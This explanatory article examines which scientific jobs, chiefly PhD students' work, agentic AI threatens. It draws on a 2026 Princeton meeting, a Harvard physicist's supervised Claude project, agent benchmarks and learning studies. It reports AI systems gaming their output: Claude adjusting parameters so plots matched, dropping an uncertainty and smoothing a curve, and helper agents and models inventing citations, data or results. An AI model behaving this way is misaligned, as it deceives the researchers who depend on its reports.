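# Which scientific jobs agentic AI threatens most, according to the Institute for Advanced Study discussion of 2026

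## What was said at the Institute for Advanced Study, and how it is known

Agentic AI refers to language models, called agents, that plan and carry out tasks of many steps, running code and using files and other software with little human direction. AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026), a column from the American Association for Cancer Research, compares agents with older chatbots using the example of grocery shopping. A chatbot could write the shopping list, while an agent with the right permissions can also place the order and have the food delivered. By spring 2026, many astrophysicists were using agents to search the literature, write code, draft proposals for telescope time and sometimes solve the research problem itself, according to Sokol's *The Last Astronomers* (2026), a feature in *Science*.

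In early February 2026, people well outside astronomy were discussing whether agentic AI would take scientists' jobs, and which scientists would lose theirs first. David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University in New York, had just published a podcast episode about a closed meeting he had attended at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. A senior astrophysicist, whom Kipping did not name, had convened the meeting and gave its main presentation. The astrophysicist said at the meeting that AI could now do roughly 90% of their own intellectual work.

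The Institute is an independent research centre, founded in 1930, where a small permanent faculty works alongside visiting scholars. It awards no degrees. Albert Einstein, Kurt Gödel and J. Robert Oppenheimer all worked there, and that history is a large part of why a remark made in one of its meeting rooms could spread so widely.

Scientific careers elsewhere mostly have three stages. A PhD student spends several years learning research by doing it under a supervisor. A postdoc has a PhD and works on a contract of a few years, usually while looking for a permanent post. The third stage is tenure, a permanent academic appointment that a university can end only for narrow reasons. "Early-career researcher" covers everyone who has not yet reached tenure. Research software engineers are outside this sequence. They are specialists who write and maintain the code that the other researchers use.

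AI can affect these jobs through exposure, displacement and deskilling. *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026), an article on Harvard scientists and AI, reports that a theoretical physicist used AI to finish a paper in two weeks. The project would have taken the physicist about four months alone, and a graduate student up to two years. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, so the tasks in this project are exposed, though nobody has lost anything yet. Displacement is the loss of posts or of openings for newcomers because AI does the work. It would begin if the physicist took on one fewer student because of the time saved. Deskilling would occur if the student kept the place but let the model do the calculations and never learned to do them.

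### A meeting about adopting AI

In his note on the listing for the 1 February 2026 episode of Cool Worlds Lab's *Cool Worlds Podcast*, Kipping wrote that he had spent "this week" at the Institute and that one meeting there had shaken him enough to make a special solo episode. The meeting therefore took place in the last week of January.

The most detailed written account of the episode is *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, an essay on DEV Community, a site for programmers. According to the essay, Kipping had come to Princeton to give a talk, dropped in at the Institute again the next day and walked into the session. He knew about machine learning but was not a specialist. He had used neural networks to study the stability of planets orbiting double stars and to look for planets that other searches had missed, but about eight years earlier he had stopped building such models himself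 because research was being published faster than he could follow.

About thirty people were present. The lead professor presented for forty minutes, a historian commented over Zoom, and open discussion followed. When the historian said that this was a historic moment and that somebody ought to document it, people laughed, though Kipping did not.

The lead professor opened by saying that AI now had complete supremacy over human coders and was better by an order of magnitude, or about tenfold. Nobody objected. This is some evidence for the claim, because the audience included people who had worked on Enzo, Illustris and Gadget, three well-known projects in cosmological simulation. Simulation codes compute how a physical system, such as a galaxy, evolves. Codes of this kind run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and people who have spent years working on one can tell good code from bad.

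Still, the audience's silence is much weaker evidence than a test, since people may let a senior colleague's opening flourish pass without fully agreeing with it. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* mentions no benchmark or timed comparison from the presentation, and it doesn't specify whether "tenfold" referred to speed, correctness or cost. A second retelling, SmarterX's *The World's Smartest People Acknowledge AI Can Do What They Do*, a post on a business blog about AI, goes further and presents AI's supremacy in coding as the consensus of the room. It adds that those present saw AI approaching the same level in analytical reasoning, problem-solving and mathematics.

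The one worked example in the DEV Community essay came from Kipping. He had an integral that Mathematica, the standard software for symbolic mathematics, could not solve. ChatGPT 5.2 solved it and wrote out the chain of substitutions, and a numerical check confirmed the answer. The model beat an established tool here, but the problem was well defined and its answer was easy to check, which is not true of a great deal of research.

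Much of the rest of the discussion was about working habits. The lead professor had given agents control of email, files, servers and calendars, using mainly Anthropic's Claude and the coding tool Cursor, with OpenAI's GPT in reserve. When asked who else had done the same, roughly a third of the room raised a hand. On a count of thirty, about twenty people had not, which qualifies later accounts that refer to everybody. The professor had started with Cursor because it displays each change to the code for approval. As the professor came to trust the agents, the approvals became a nuisance, so the professor moved to Claude, which splits a job among sub-agents and works without stopping for those approvals. To check results, the professor solved a problem with one model, verified the solution with a second and discussed it with a third.

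The lead professor described long stretches of trial and error with the tools, sometimes typing at them in capitals, and paid hundreds of dollars a month for subscriptions. In the professor's view, most people try the tools once, get poor results and give up, while those who persist gain a large advantage. The meeting was meant to help more colleagues persist.

When someone asked about privacy, the lead professor answered that the advantage was too great for the loss of privacy to matter. The professor also acknowledged ethical concerns about lost jobs, energy consumption, climate damage and the concentration of power among billionaires, but set them all aside. Kipping summed up the mood of the room as "ethics be damned". Over lunch, people discussed how investors would recover their money. They guessed that the companies would raise prices steeply once scientists depended on the tools and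 their own skills had faded, or that the companies would demand a share of any patents.

### What the 90% figure measures

The lead professor's number was a loose estimate about the professor's own work. The professor said it might be 60% or 99%.

The lead professor's range is wider than it may seem. If the machine's share of a project takes no time at all, which is a generous assumption, and the professor works the same hours as before, then AI doing a share *s* of the work raises output by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). That factor is 2.5 at 60%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so output at the top of the range is forty times output at the bottom. A research group that becomes two and a half times as productive may just write more papers, but one that becomes a hundred times as productive has to ask what its junior members are for. In the DEV Community essay's forecast, heavy users write three or four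 papers a year instead of one, which on the same arithmetic corresponds to a share of about 67% to 75%.

It is also unclear whether the percentage refers to hours, tasks or scientific value. These would give different answers, since an hour spent choosing the right problem can be worth more than a week of calculation. The figure is a tenured scientist's rough self-assessment of exposure, and tenured scientists are among the people least likely to lose a post over it. A senior professor's mix of reading, judging, writing and supervising differs from the work of a postdoc or a research software engineer, and the figure includes no estimate for them or anyone else.

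Other astronomers were more guarded that winter. On 30 January, the week of the meeting, the Oxford astrophysicist Héloïse Stevance (2026) published *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it*, a comment on the ethics of delegating scientific decisions to machines. Stevance began with the news that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted papers containing citations that a model had invented. Offner (2026), in *AI Reaches for the Stars*, a survey of AI in astronomy, saw huge potential for faster discovery but judged that the technology's current capabilities and trustworthiness fell short.

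Two cases that Sokol collected at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest how a professor could sincerely arrive at 90% and a sincere colleague could find that figure absurd. Alyssa Goodman had been trying for years to isolate the motion of a distant galaxy's spiral arms from other patterns in the data. ChatGPT solved the problem in a few minutes, and Goodman's group planned several papers on the result. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the center's AI group, asked the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in Einstein-Gauss-Bonnet gravity, an alternative to Einstein's theory. Both failed "miserably". Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper that, on a close reading, restated known ideas in a convoluted way. These are single cases from the first half of 2026, and the models have improved since. But they show that an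 average such as 90% can hide large differences between problems, so what scientists see will depend on the problems they work on.

### From one professor to "scientists"

Within days, one person's estimate was being reported as a group's finding. *Leading Researchers Report AI Tools Handle 90% of Intellectual Work* (2026), published on 5 February by the cryptocurrency recruitment site crypto.jobs, says "leading scientists" at a Princeton meeting revealed that agents perform up to 90% of their intellectual workload. The only hedge left was "up to". The article also says the researchers reported that AI handles hypothesis generation and even experimental design, and the rest is mostly career advice for blockchain developers. Neither of these additional claims about AI appears in the fuller retellings of the podcast, and experimental design would be an odd topic for a room of theorists and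 simulators to dwell on.

A day later the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC carried *Elite Scientists Admit AI Now Does Most of Their Thinking* (2026), whose headline dropped the 90% figure but kept the generalisation. The story's summary was more careful, saying that "some scientists" had handed over emails, files and calendars. BitDegree, a third site with a crypto readership, ran *AI Takes Over Research Tasks, Scientists Voice New Fears*, which left out the 90% figure altogether. It reported that many scientists now relied on AI for work they used to do themselves, and that the group agreed the shift was widespread.

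SmarterX handled the figure best, presenting the 90% as the lead faculty member's statement about that person's own abilities. But the post put the episode under the heading of an "emergency meeting". The DEV Community essay describes a senior scientist encouraging colleagues to take up a tool, and nothing in it suggests an emergency. The story also reached other science broadcasters. Summify's *David Kipping*, a page of automated video summaries, lists a video by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder on AI in theoretical physics among those that refer to him.

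Headlines can also understate what AI can do. On 1 December 2026 the Russian site InoSMI published a translation of a *New York Times* article by Kenneth Chang under a headline saying that a field had been identified where AI is powerless and only people can work (Chang, 2026, *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*). The article made a milder argument, that AI had already revolutionised some areas of mathematics but physics was a different case. InoSMI's page also has a second title, a question about whether physics is next.

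The number of articles about the Princeton meeting adds little to the evidence for it, because *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, SmarterX and BitDegree all rely on one witness, Kipping. He was speaking from memory a few days after a session that had no cameras. He did not name the lead professor, so outsiders cannot ask that person for a correction. The quotations in the retellings are also inexact. In the DEV Community essay, Kipping discusses a fusion reactor that no human understands and says he is unsure about living in a world where everything is "just magic, fantasy". In BitDegree's version of what is evidently the same remark, it is a world where "everything around me is just magic". The meaning is the same, but the wording of any single quotation deserves little weight. The DEV Community essay's closing note also misdates the meeting to 2025.

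Sokol, reporting independently, names the Institute for Advanced Study and the Space Telescope Science Institute among major institutions that rushed to hold meetings on language models and agents. People elsewhere also described to Sokol the mood that Kipping reported. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoc at the Center for Astrophysics, said that he and his colleagues had all come to realise that "these tools are about to take over". This makes Kipping's account of the atmosphere easy to believe, but it does not confirm what the lead professor said or that the whole room agreed.

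### Who named which jobs

Job losses came up at the meeting as one of several ethical concerns, and the lead professor moved on. The meeting did not rank jobs by risk. Other people later made the claims about particular groups of scientists.

| Speaker | Remarks on jobs |
|---|---|
| The lead professor | Acknowledged job losses as a concern and set it aside; singled out no occupation |
| Others in the room | Worried about losing their own skills, by BitDegree's account; no recorded remark on particular posts |
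| Kipping, on the podcast | Would probably not work with a student who refused AI on principle; could imagine someone asking why anyone should spend five years training a scientist; expected scientists to recruit fewer co-authors for a single skill |
| The writer of *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* | Called young scientists the most exposed and tenured professors relatively safe |
| The writer at crypto.jobs | Drew lessons for blockchain developers |

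The essay's ranking, with the young at the bottom and the tenured at the top, is the closest the coverage comes to identifying whose job is in danger. The ranking is in the essay writer's own voice, and the comparison that supports it, between the yearly cost of a PhD student and the price of a model subscription, is also not attributed to anyone. Kipping may well have said both things in the episode, since the passage moves between his views and the writer's without distinguishing them. Either way, the ranking is an argument about costs, not a conclusion agreed at the meeting, and citing the Institute as its source would overstate its authority.

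Kipping said he was not endorsing this thought about training, only that he could imagine someone having it. A guest speaker at New York University's physics department had already gone further in public in September 2025, four months before the Princeton meeting. Sokol reports that the speaker left an AI agent called Denario running while he talked, and it produced whole scientific papers on the screen behind him. He told the audience, mostly graduate students, that with tools like this, nobody needed graduate students any more.

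## PhD students: can an AI agent do their projects?

The argument about PhD students from the Princeton meeting compares their cost and speed with those of an AI model. According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, a PhD student costs about $100,000 a year in salary, health insurance and tuition, while a model subscription costs $20 a month. A first-year project takes the student twelve months and the model an evening. Kipping used this comparison to raise, without endorsing, the question of why anyone should still train scientists.

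Twenty dollars a month is $240 a year, so at these prices the student costs a little over 400 times as much as the subscription. But the lead professor's subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars a month. If "hundreds" means anything from $200 to $900, the student costs about 9 to 42 times as much.

These ratios include only the cost of the software. Someone also has to set the task and check the answer, and that person's time costs money. How much time this takes depends on whether an agent can do a student's project in an evening.

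### A second-year project with a professor in charge

The best-documented attempt is the two-week physics paper that Pattison reported. The physicist was Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who wrote a standard textbook on quantum field theory. His post *Vibe physics*, which Anthropic published on its website in March 2026, is the fullest account.

According to Schwartz, first-year graduate students mostly take courses. Second-years get a well-defined project with an established method and a near-certain result, so the supervisor can quickly spot mistakes. From the third year, students work on open problems, where they must choose their own approximations and sometimes discover that the original question was mistaken. Schwartz gave Claude a second-year project, reasoning that a model that failed at this would certainly fail at open problems.

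The project concerned the particles that spray out when electrons and positrons collide. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter, and theory predicts how often each value should occur. The standard approximation breaks down at one kink in that distribution, called the Sudakov shoulder. The goal was to correct the prediction there by resummation, a technique for adding up large terms that the standard approximation leaves out.

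Schwartz first gave all the leading models a single prompt asking for the whole paper, and they all failed. He then tried coaching Claude Opus 4.5 through the work using only typed instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass along calculations from GPT and Gemini. The three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages, and Claude's first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours. By the end of the third day, Claude had written a professional-looking 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

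That draft was the closest Schwartz's experiment came to completing a project in an evening, and it was wrong. Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. In a plot with an uncertainty band, it had dropped one source of uncertainty because the variations looked too large, and then smoothed the curve. The most serious error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied it unmodified from a different physical system, and Schwartz missed the mistake at first. He needed hours to confirm what was wrong, but Claude then fixed it after a short instruction. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. Pattison reports that Schwartz did his own calculations throughout, without showing them to Claude.

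Schwartz counted 270 sessions, 110 drafts, 51,248 messages and about 50 to 60 hours of his own oversight. That is roughly 15 messages for every minute of oversight, so he cannot have typed most of them, and the total presumably includes the agent's exchanges with its own tools. The paper appeared on 5 January 2026. It contains a new factorisation theorem, which splits a complicated prediction into pieces that physicists can calculate separately. A follow-up project is comparing the paper's predictions with experimental data.

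Accounts differ on how long the work would have taken without AI. Sokol says a year, while Schwartz estimated one to two years if he worked with a second-year student and three to five months if he worked alone. His claim that AI sped up his research tenfold refers to working alone. It is near the top of the range his estimates allow, since three to five months is about 6.5 to 11 times the two weeks the work took with AI. All of these figures are one expert's guesses, because nobody did the work without AI.

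Schwartz's guesses also weaken the argument from cost. They suggest that a student was slower than the professor even before AI, so a professor who wanted only the result would have worked alone. Professors take on students largely to train them, and the price comparison leaves out the value of that training.

At an assumed round rate of $150 an hour for a professor's time, Schwartz's hours of oversight cost between $7,500 and $9,000, and a month of heavy subscriptions adds perhaps $300. One to two years of a student costs $100,000 to $200,000, or between 11 and 26 times as much. This comparison favors the agent because it charges the student's whole salary to one project, even though second-years also take courses. Students need supervision too, but an hour a week for one to two years would barely change the ratio. About 96% of the agent's cost is the professor's time, so the price of the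 subscription hardly matters. The hours professors can spend checking the agent's work limit how many students a department could replace this way.

### The forecast that AI would match postdocs

Schwartz judged that models had reached the level of a first-year student around August 2025 and a second-year student by December. Using what he called "blunt extrapolation", he estimated that they would reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoc in about March 2027.

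The date follows from the premises. If models gain one student-year every four months, the remaining three or four years of a PhD take 12 to 16 months, which gives a date between December 2026 and April 2027. But the trend rests on only two points, both one professor's impressions. It also counts every year of a PhD as an equal step, although by Schwartz's own description third-year work is a different kind of task. He thought the models were already creative but lacked taste, meaning a sense of which directions are likely to lead somewhere.

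Schwartz's public statements that spring were bolder. At a meeting in Denver, he told early-career physicists that AI would keep getting better at physics and "We will not" (Chua 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). In the abstract for a June talk, *The Evolution of Science in the Age of AI* (2026), he wrote that the agents of the previous six months had already brought in the era of artificial general intelligence. A physics student at the Center for Astrophysics, speaking anonymously to Sokol, took *Vibe physics* to imply that everyone in the student's office was obsolete until their third year. The student doubted that they were so easy to replace, but was also using agents.

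### The Denario demonstration

The speaker who demonstrated Denario at New York University in September 2025 asked why anyone would wait months for a young scientist when an AI can answer within an hour. Matthew Daunt, a seventh-year student in the audience, told Sokol that the talk was bizarre, because even Denario's most impressive papers did not look very useful scientifically. The remark that nobody needed graduate students any more angered him. He said "I'm not cattle," as remembered by David Hogg, an astrophysicist at the university who met him straight after the talk.

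Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) make a more modest claim for their system, Denario. In *The Denario project*, they describe it as a research assistant and write that automating science is not the goal. Its modules propose an idea, check the literature, plan the method, run the analysis, write the paper and review it. The developers tried it on problems from astrophysics to neuroscience and asked specialists in each field to judge the papers.

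The materials-science test shows most clearly what Denario could do without help. The evaluators wrote ten prompts, ranging from a broad question to a detailed plan, about how water moves between sheets of graphene with different chemical groups attached. Two runs failed completely. The other eight earned full marks for recognising the problem and 75% of the marks for choosing methods, but only about 45% for scientific insight and 33% for novelty. Some of the calculated diffusion rates were wrong by an order of magnitude. Denario also appeared to have sometimes relied on memorised information instead of analysing the data.

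With a very detailed prompt, Denario produced a paper that the evaluators considered a solid foundation for publishable work. The prompt described 91 simulations, pointed to results the researchers had already computed, and specified which comparisons to make and which plots to draw. Anyone who can write such a prompt has already done much of the project's thinking. The speaker's figure of one hour therefore excludes the time an expert spends beforehand, just as the $20 subscription price excludes the time Schwartz spent afterwards. Denario's models date from 2025 and its error rates are probably out of date, but newer agents have also struggled when given only a broad question.

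### First-year students in charge of the models

*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a course on galaxies in which seven first-year PhD students at the University of Arizona attempted original research with language models in the autumn of 2025. None had Schwartz's expertise, and five were doing research in other branches of astronomy. The students were to find an open question, gather data or run a calculation with a model's help, and write a paper good enough to send to a journal. Most used the models for 5 to 10 hours in total, and one for about 30.

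All the students completed a draft on an unsolved question, but none was ready to submit. About half the students thought the models had saved time. Around 20% of the time, the models gave false citations, wrong links or incorrect summaries of papers. When one student asked for measurement uncertainties that did not exist in the literature, the model often invented them by taking 10% of the measured value. It also wrote code to fetch data from archives that do not exist.

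Another student simulated three stars disturbed by a passing clump of dark matter and kept getting physically impossible results. The AI models had mixed parameters from two papers in their description of the Milky Way's gravity, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini could find the error, so the student had to find it. However, ChatGPT did correctly work out from a plot of the system's energy and angular momentum that an equation in the code was wrong.

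The class is weak evidence of what agents can do, because it had seven students and no comparison group, and the students worked mostly through chat. The contrast with Schwartz is more informative, because he worked at almost the same time with models of a similar generation and got a publishable paper, which the class did not. But he also had a better tool, at least five times as many hours as most of the students, and long experience in the subject, and nobody can say how much each of these contributed. The students warned that the models are riskier outside one's own field, because the user has to know enough to recognise a wrong answer. This was true for Schwartz as well, which suggests that an agent is most useful to somebody who could have done the project without it.

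### Agents working alone on open questions

Schwartz's project had a known method, and he supervised every step. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without either advantage in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so that the agent could not look up the answers, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing power for experiments.

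The agents did all the engineering, which included repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and they produced complete papers. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. With more than four days left, it committed to a paper arguing that no good detector of the intended kind existed. Automated reviewers kept pointing out serious weaknesses, and the agents responded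 by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new model that July, they saw most of the same failures, but this agent ran out of money in just over two days.

Unlike Claude in its work for Schwartz, the agents did not fake results. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught the five cases in which its helpers had invented or misreported something.

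Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the agents' automated reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, so bias among the human graders is unlikely to explain the rejections.

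A larger test of newer models, *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. For it, 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 projects, which had originally taken an average of about 270 days each. The agent gets a brief like the one a supervisor gives at the start of a project, and has up to ten hours to return numerical results and a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every condition that the physicist considers essential to valid research. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27.4% of its attempts, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 23.2%.

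The agents had ten hours, about the length of a long evening, so this is close to a direct test of the claim in the DEV Community essay. In December 2025, a single prompt failed on every model Schwartz tried. Less than a year later, the best agent completed about one in four research projects without supervision. The rate might be higher for typical student projects, since some tasks come from papers in *Nature*. You and colleagues did not give students the same briefs and time limit, so there is no human score for comparison.

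Opus 5.5 tried each project three times. It succeeded in a quarter of its attempts and at least once on 44.6% of the projects, but a supervisor given three finished papers would still have to work out which one, if any, to believe. Checking the numbers would not be enough, because they were correct in 45.8% of attempts, and in many of those the research still fell short.

The results also bear on Schwartz's forecast. OpenAI's best score more than tripled in a few months, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.1% of attempts passed. Another gain of the same number of points by March 2027 would bring it to about 40%, and another tripling would bring it to about 75%. The forecast looks too early if the score reaches only 40%, but reasonable if it reaches 75%, at least for projects that begin with a brief from somebody else.

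### Which parts of a project still need an expert

Agents are strongest once somebody has stated the problem precisely. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six sets of test problems and found that most of the models' apparent mistakes came from faults in the questions or the grading. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on CritPt, a collection of advanced problems written by specialists, was 32.3%, but its score rose to 87.5% on the 54 problems that the experts checked and kept. Ansari and colleagues also gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents have not fully solved any of them.

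Checking is divided in a similar way. Schwartz had to tell Claude which standard tests to apply, and Claude did each one in about five minutes. He estimated that a student who did not know how to do them might have needed two weeks for each. Agents often check badly on their own. You and colleagues found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts. In a typical case, the agent verified its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not expose the error. In 34% of the failed attempts, the agent lacked an expert's intuition, for example about which source of error mattered most in an experiment. Gaps in physics knowledge were a much less common cause.

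Agents' literature searches have improved but still need supervision. The authors who graded the papers for Kirgis and colleagues were impressed by the agents' reviews of earlier work, a large improvement on the false citations in Arizona. But the agents' two papers cited 16 and 36 works, while the originals cited 52 and 69, and problems with the literature contributed to 27% of GPT-6 Astra's failures.

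Choosing the question is harder to test. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent picked its own questions and carried them through to five papers with results that others could verify. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so the ratings are only suggestive. Models can contribute ideas within a question that people have chosen. Anthropic (2026) describes how physicists worked out a formula by hand for small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 Pro then spotted the pattern and proposed a general formula, which another version of the model proved after about 12 hours.

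In late 2026, an agent can do most of the calculation, coding, plotting and drafting in a student's project once someone has set the question and the method. An expert still has to choose a question worth answering, notice when an approach has failed, and decide whether to believe the result. In a second-year project of the kind Schwartz describes, the professor already made many of these decisions and the student did the rest of the work, so these projects are the most exposed to AI. Students in later years make more of these decisions themselves, and agents are still poor at making them.

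Michael Brenner, an applied mathematician who spoke on the Harvard panel that Pattison covered, expects universities to respond by raising the standard for a PhD. He predicted that students will no longer earn one for routine projects that a machine can do faster, and will have to take on questions that matter. If he is right, second-year students may have to start with the kind of open problem that Schwartz leaves until the third year.

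## What is lost if fewer students are trained

Brenner's prediction does not account for how students have usually learned to work on open problems, which is by first working through routine ones. The same difficulty underlies the main reply to the cost comparison, which is that a student's salary pays for part of a scientist's training as well as a paper, while an AI subscription pays only for the paper.

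People who make this reply usually argue that scientists acquire judgment by doing routine work and getting it wrong, and that they need this judgment to notice when an AI's plausible result is false. If universities hand the routine work to AI, the argument goes, they will eventually run short of people who can check its results. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, David Hogg (2026) gives a different reply, which would hold even if AI needed no checking.

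### Students as the purpose of research

Hogg posted his white paper in February 2026, some months after he met Matthew Daunt, the student whom the Denario talk had angered. According to Sokol, about 100 people emailed Hogg within a few days, in a field of only a few thousand researchers.

Hogg's central claim, a version of Kant's categorical imperative, is that people are always the ends of research and never merely the means. In practice, this means a professor should give a student a task only if the student will benefit from doing it. Hogg therefore dislikes hearing that a model does something "better than a graduate student". Nobody minds that a calculator does long division better than a twelve-year-old, because children have little reason to keep doing long division once they have learned it. But Hogg thinks a PhD student in astrophysics should be writing code, reading the literature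 and plotting results.

His claim depends partly on what astrophysics is for. Hogg says it has no "clinical value", meaning its results have no practical use. Nothing changes for anybody if the universe is 13.79 billion years old instead of 13.77 billion. He concludes that short-term results in astrophysics matter less than the people who produce them, but accepts that this may be debatable in a science that can help people directly. A cancer laboratory would have a reason to use agents instead of students if doing so could produce a treatment sooner.

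Hogg also argues that astrophysicists do not do the work to learn the answers, because anyone able to earn the PhD could make enough money in finance to pay several astrophysicists, who would find the answers faster. This is a good argument that astrophysicists value the work for its own sake, but it does not explain why taxpayers should fund it. Hogg acknowledges that astronomers must spend other people's money efficiently, and that this conflicts slightly with treating students as ends. He does not settle which principle should take priority if an agent can make a measurement far more cheaply than a student.

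Hogg is surer about two policies that he rejects. Under one of them, "let-them-cook", astronomers would encourage models to plan, carry out and publish research, and would mostly read the results. Hogg estimates that a model can produce papers about 100,000 times as fast as a human team, roughly the ratio of ten weeks to one minute. With 10,000 copies running at once, the factor could reach a billion. People could not read, check or cite so much work. And since they learn astrophysics only by doing new research, there would eventually be no astrophysicists. Hogg's ratio covers only the time to produce a paper. Schwartz found that checking takes far longer, so a field that published at Hogg's rate would publish papers that nobody had checked.

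Under "ban-and-punish", the field would forbid all but the most menial uses of language models and penalise offenders. Hogg thinks a ban would violate academic freedom and deny early-career researchers a faster way to do their projects, and that enforcing it would be impossible or take up much of astronomers' time. He believes there must be a middle way but has not found it. He passes on a rule of thumb from his colleague Adrian Price-Whelan, which is to ask a model only for what one would ask of a colleague who is not a co-author. Such a colleague might find a reference or help to speed up some code, but would not write the code. That rule would exclude much of what the lead professor in Princeton left to agents.

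### The value of being confused

Minas Karamanis, a cosmology postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley, defends routine work in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay on the blog Ergosphere. Karamanis imagines two new PhD students, Alice and Bob, each given a project that their supervisor could finish in a month or two. Alice spends a year on hers, reading the papers and fixing the code herself. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, debug the code and write the text. Their weekly meetings with the supervisor look the same, and both publish sound papers. But Alice has learned to see when a plot is wrong, while Bob is still a beginner without his agent.

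In Karamanis's view, students learn from their failures, and nobody can tell in advance which failures will teach them something. An afternoon of debugging may help with a different problem three years later. A student who skips the confusion doesn't save time, because working through it was supposed to produce the understanding.

Karamanis uses agents regularly, as do most members of the same research group. But those colleagues learned to do the work first, so they know what the code should do before they ask for it. They could carry on without AI, though more slowly. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, deputy director of the AI group at the Center for Astrophysics, similarly told Sokol that he had learned to code and to supervise students before the agents arrived, which put him in a "sweet spot" to benefit from them without trusting them blindly.

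Alice and Bob are invented, so their story illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. It also assumes that Bob learns nothing from a year of discussing his results with a supervisor every week, which seems too pessimistic.

In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026), Roberto Trotta, a cosmologist at the International School for Advanced Studies in Trieste, warns that a generation of research students "might become little more than prompt engineers" and lack the expertise to supervise AI agents. Universities might also replace PhD fellowships with much cheaper credits for running agents. Deskilling would then lead to displacement, since it is hard to justify spending $100,000 a year on a student who only writes prompts. Trotta's evidence comes from experiments on essay writing and creative thinking, and he says only that it seems plausible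 that the effects carry over to science.

*The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* retells a comparison with satellite navigation from Kipping's podcast. Drivers lost their mental map of their surroundings once a device gave them directions, and people would lose their skill in coding and mathematical reasoning in the same way, on a much larger scale. Many drivers accept the loss because the device nearly always works and they can see whether they have arrived. A researcher with an open question has no such confirmation, so losing the skill is more serious. Older drivers also had the skill to begin with, whereas students who start with agents may never acquire it.

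### Experiments on learning with AI

Researchers have tested whether people learn less when AI does part of the work, often with people learning to program. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 59 computer science undergraduates three short C programming exercises and analysed the results of 55. One group could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the other could search the web without AI. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises, and the other group scored 69%. All the students then answered ten questions about the exercises without seeing their code, and the markers did not know who had used AI. The ChatGPT group scored 41% on these questions, against 53% for the other group. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%.

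The gap hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT users had apparently learned less at the start, not forgotten faster. But the questions covered details of the exercises as well as general programming. Students who could paste the whole task into ChatGPT may never have looked closely at the code, and failing to remember it does not make them worse programmers. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier study in which AI improved Python beginners' code without significantly affecting what they remembered immediately or a week later.

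A trial by Shen and Tamkin comes closer to a PhD student's situation, because its 52 participants were developers learning an unfamiliar code library. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a test without it and did not save a significant amount of time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes a similar pattern among about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it.

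In other trials AI helped people learn, and this seems to be because it left more of the work to them. The same review includes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication. The participants did the communicating while the AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from AI that instructors designed.

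*AI Cosmos* (2026) compares three kinds of AI help in a randomised trial with 54 people learning competitive programming. One group had an ordinary assistant that answered requests, another had a model acting as a teacher, and a third had a workbench where they wrote, ran and debugged code with AI support. The workbench group improved most, whether their starting scores were low or high. Every group had AI, so the trial does not show whether any of them learned more than they would have without it. The researchers had also developed the workbench themselves.

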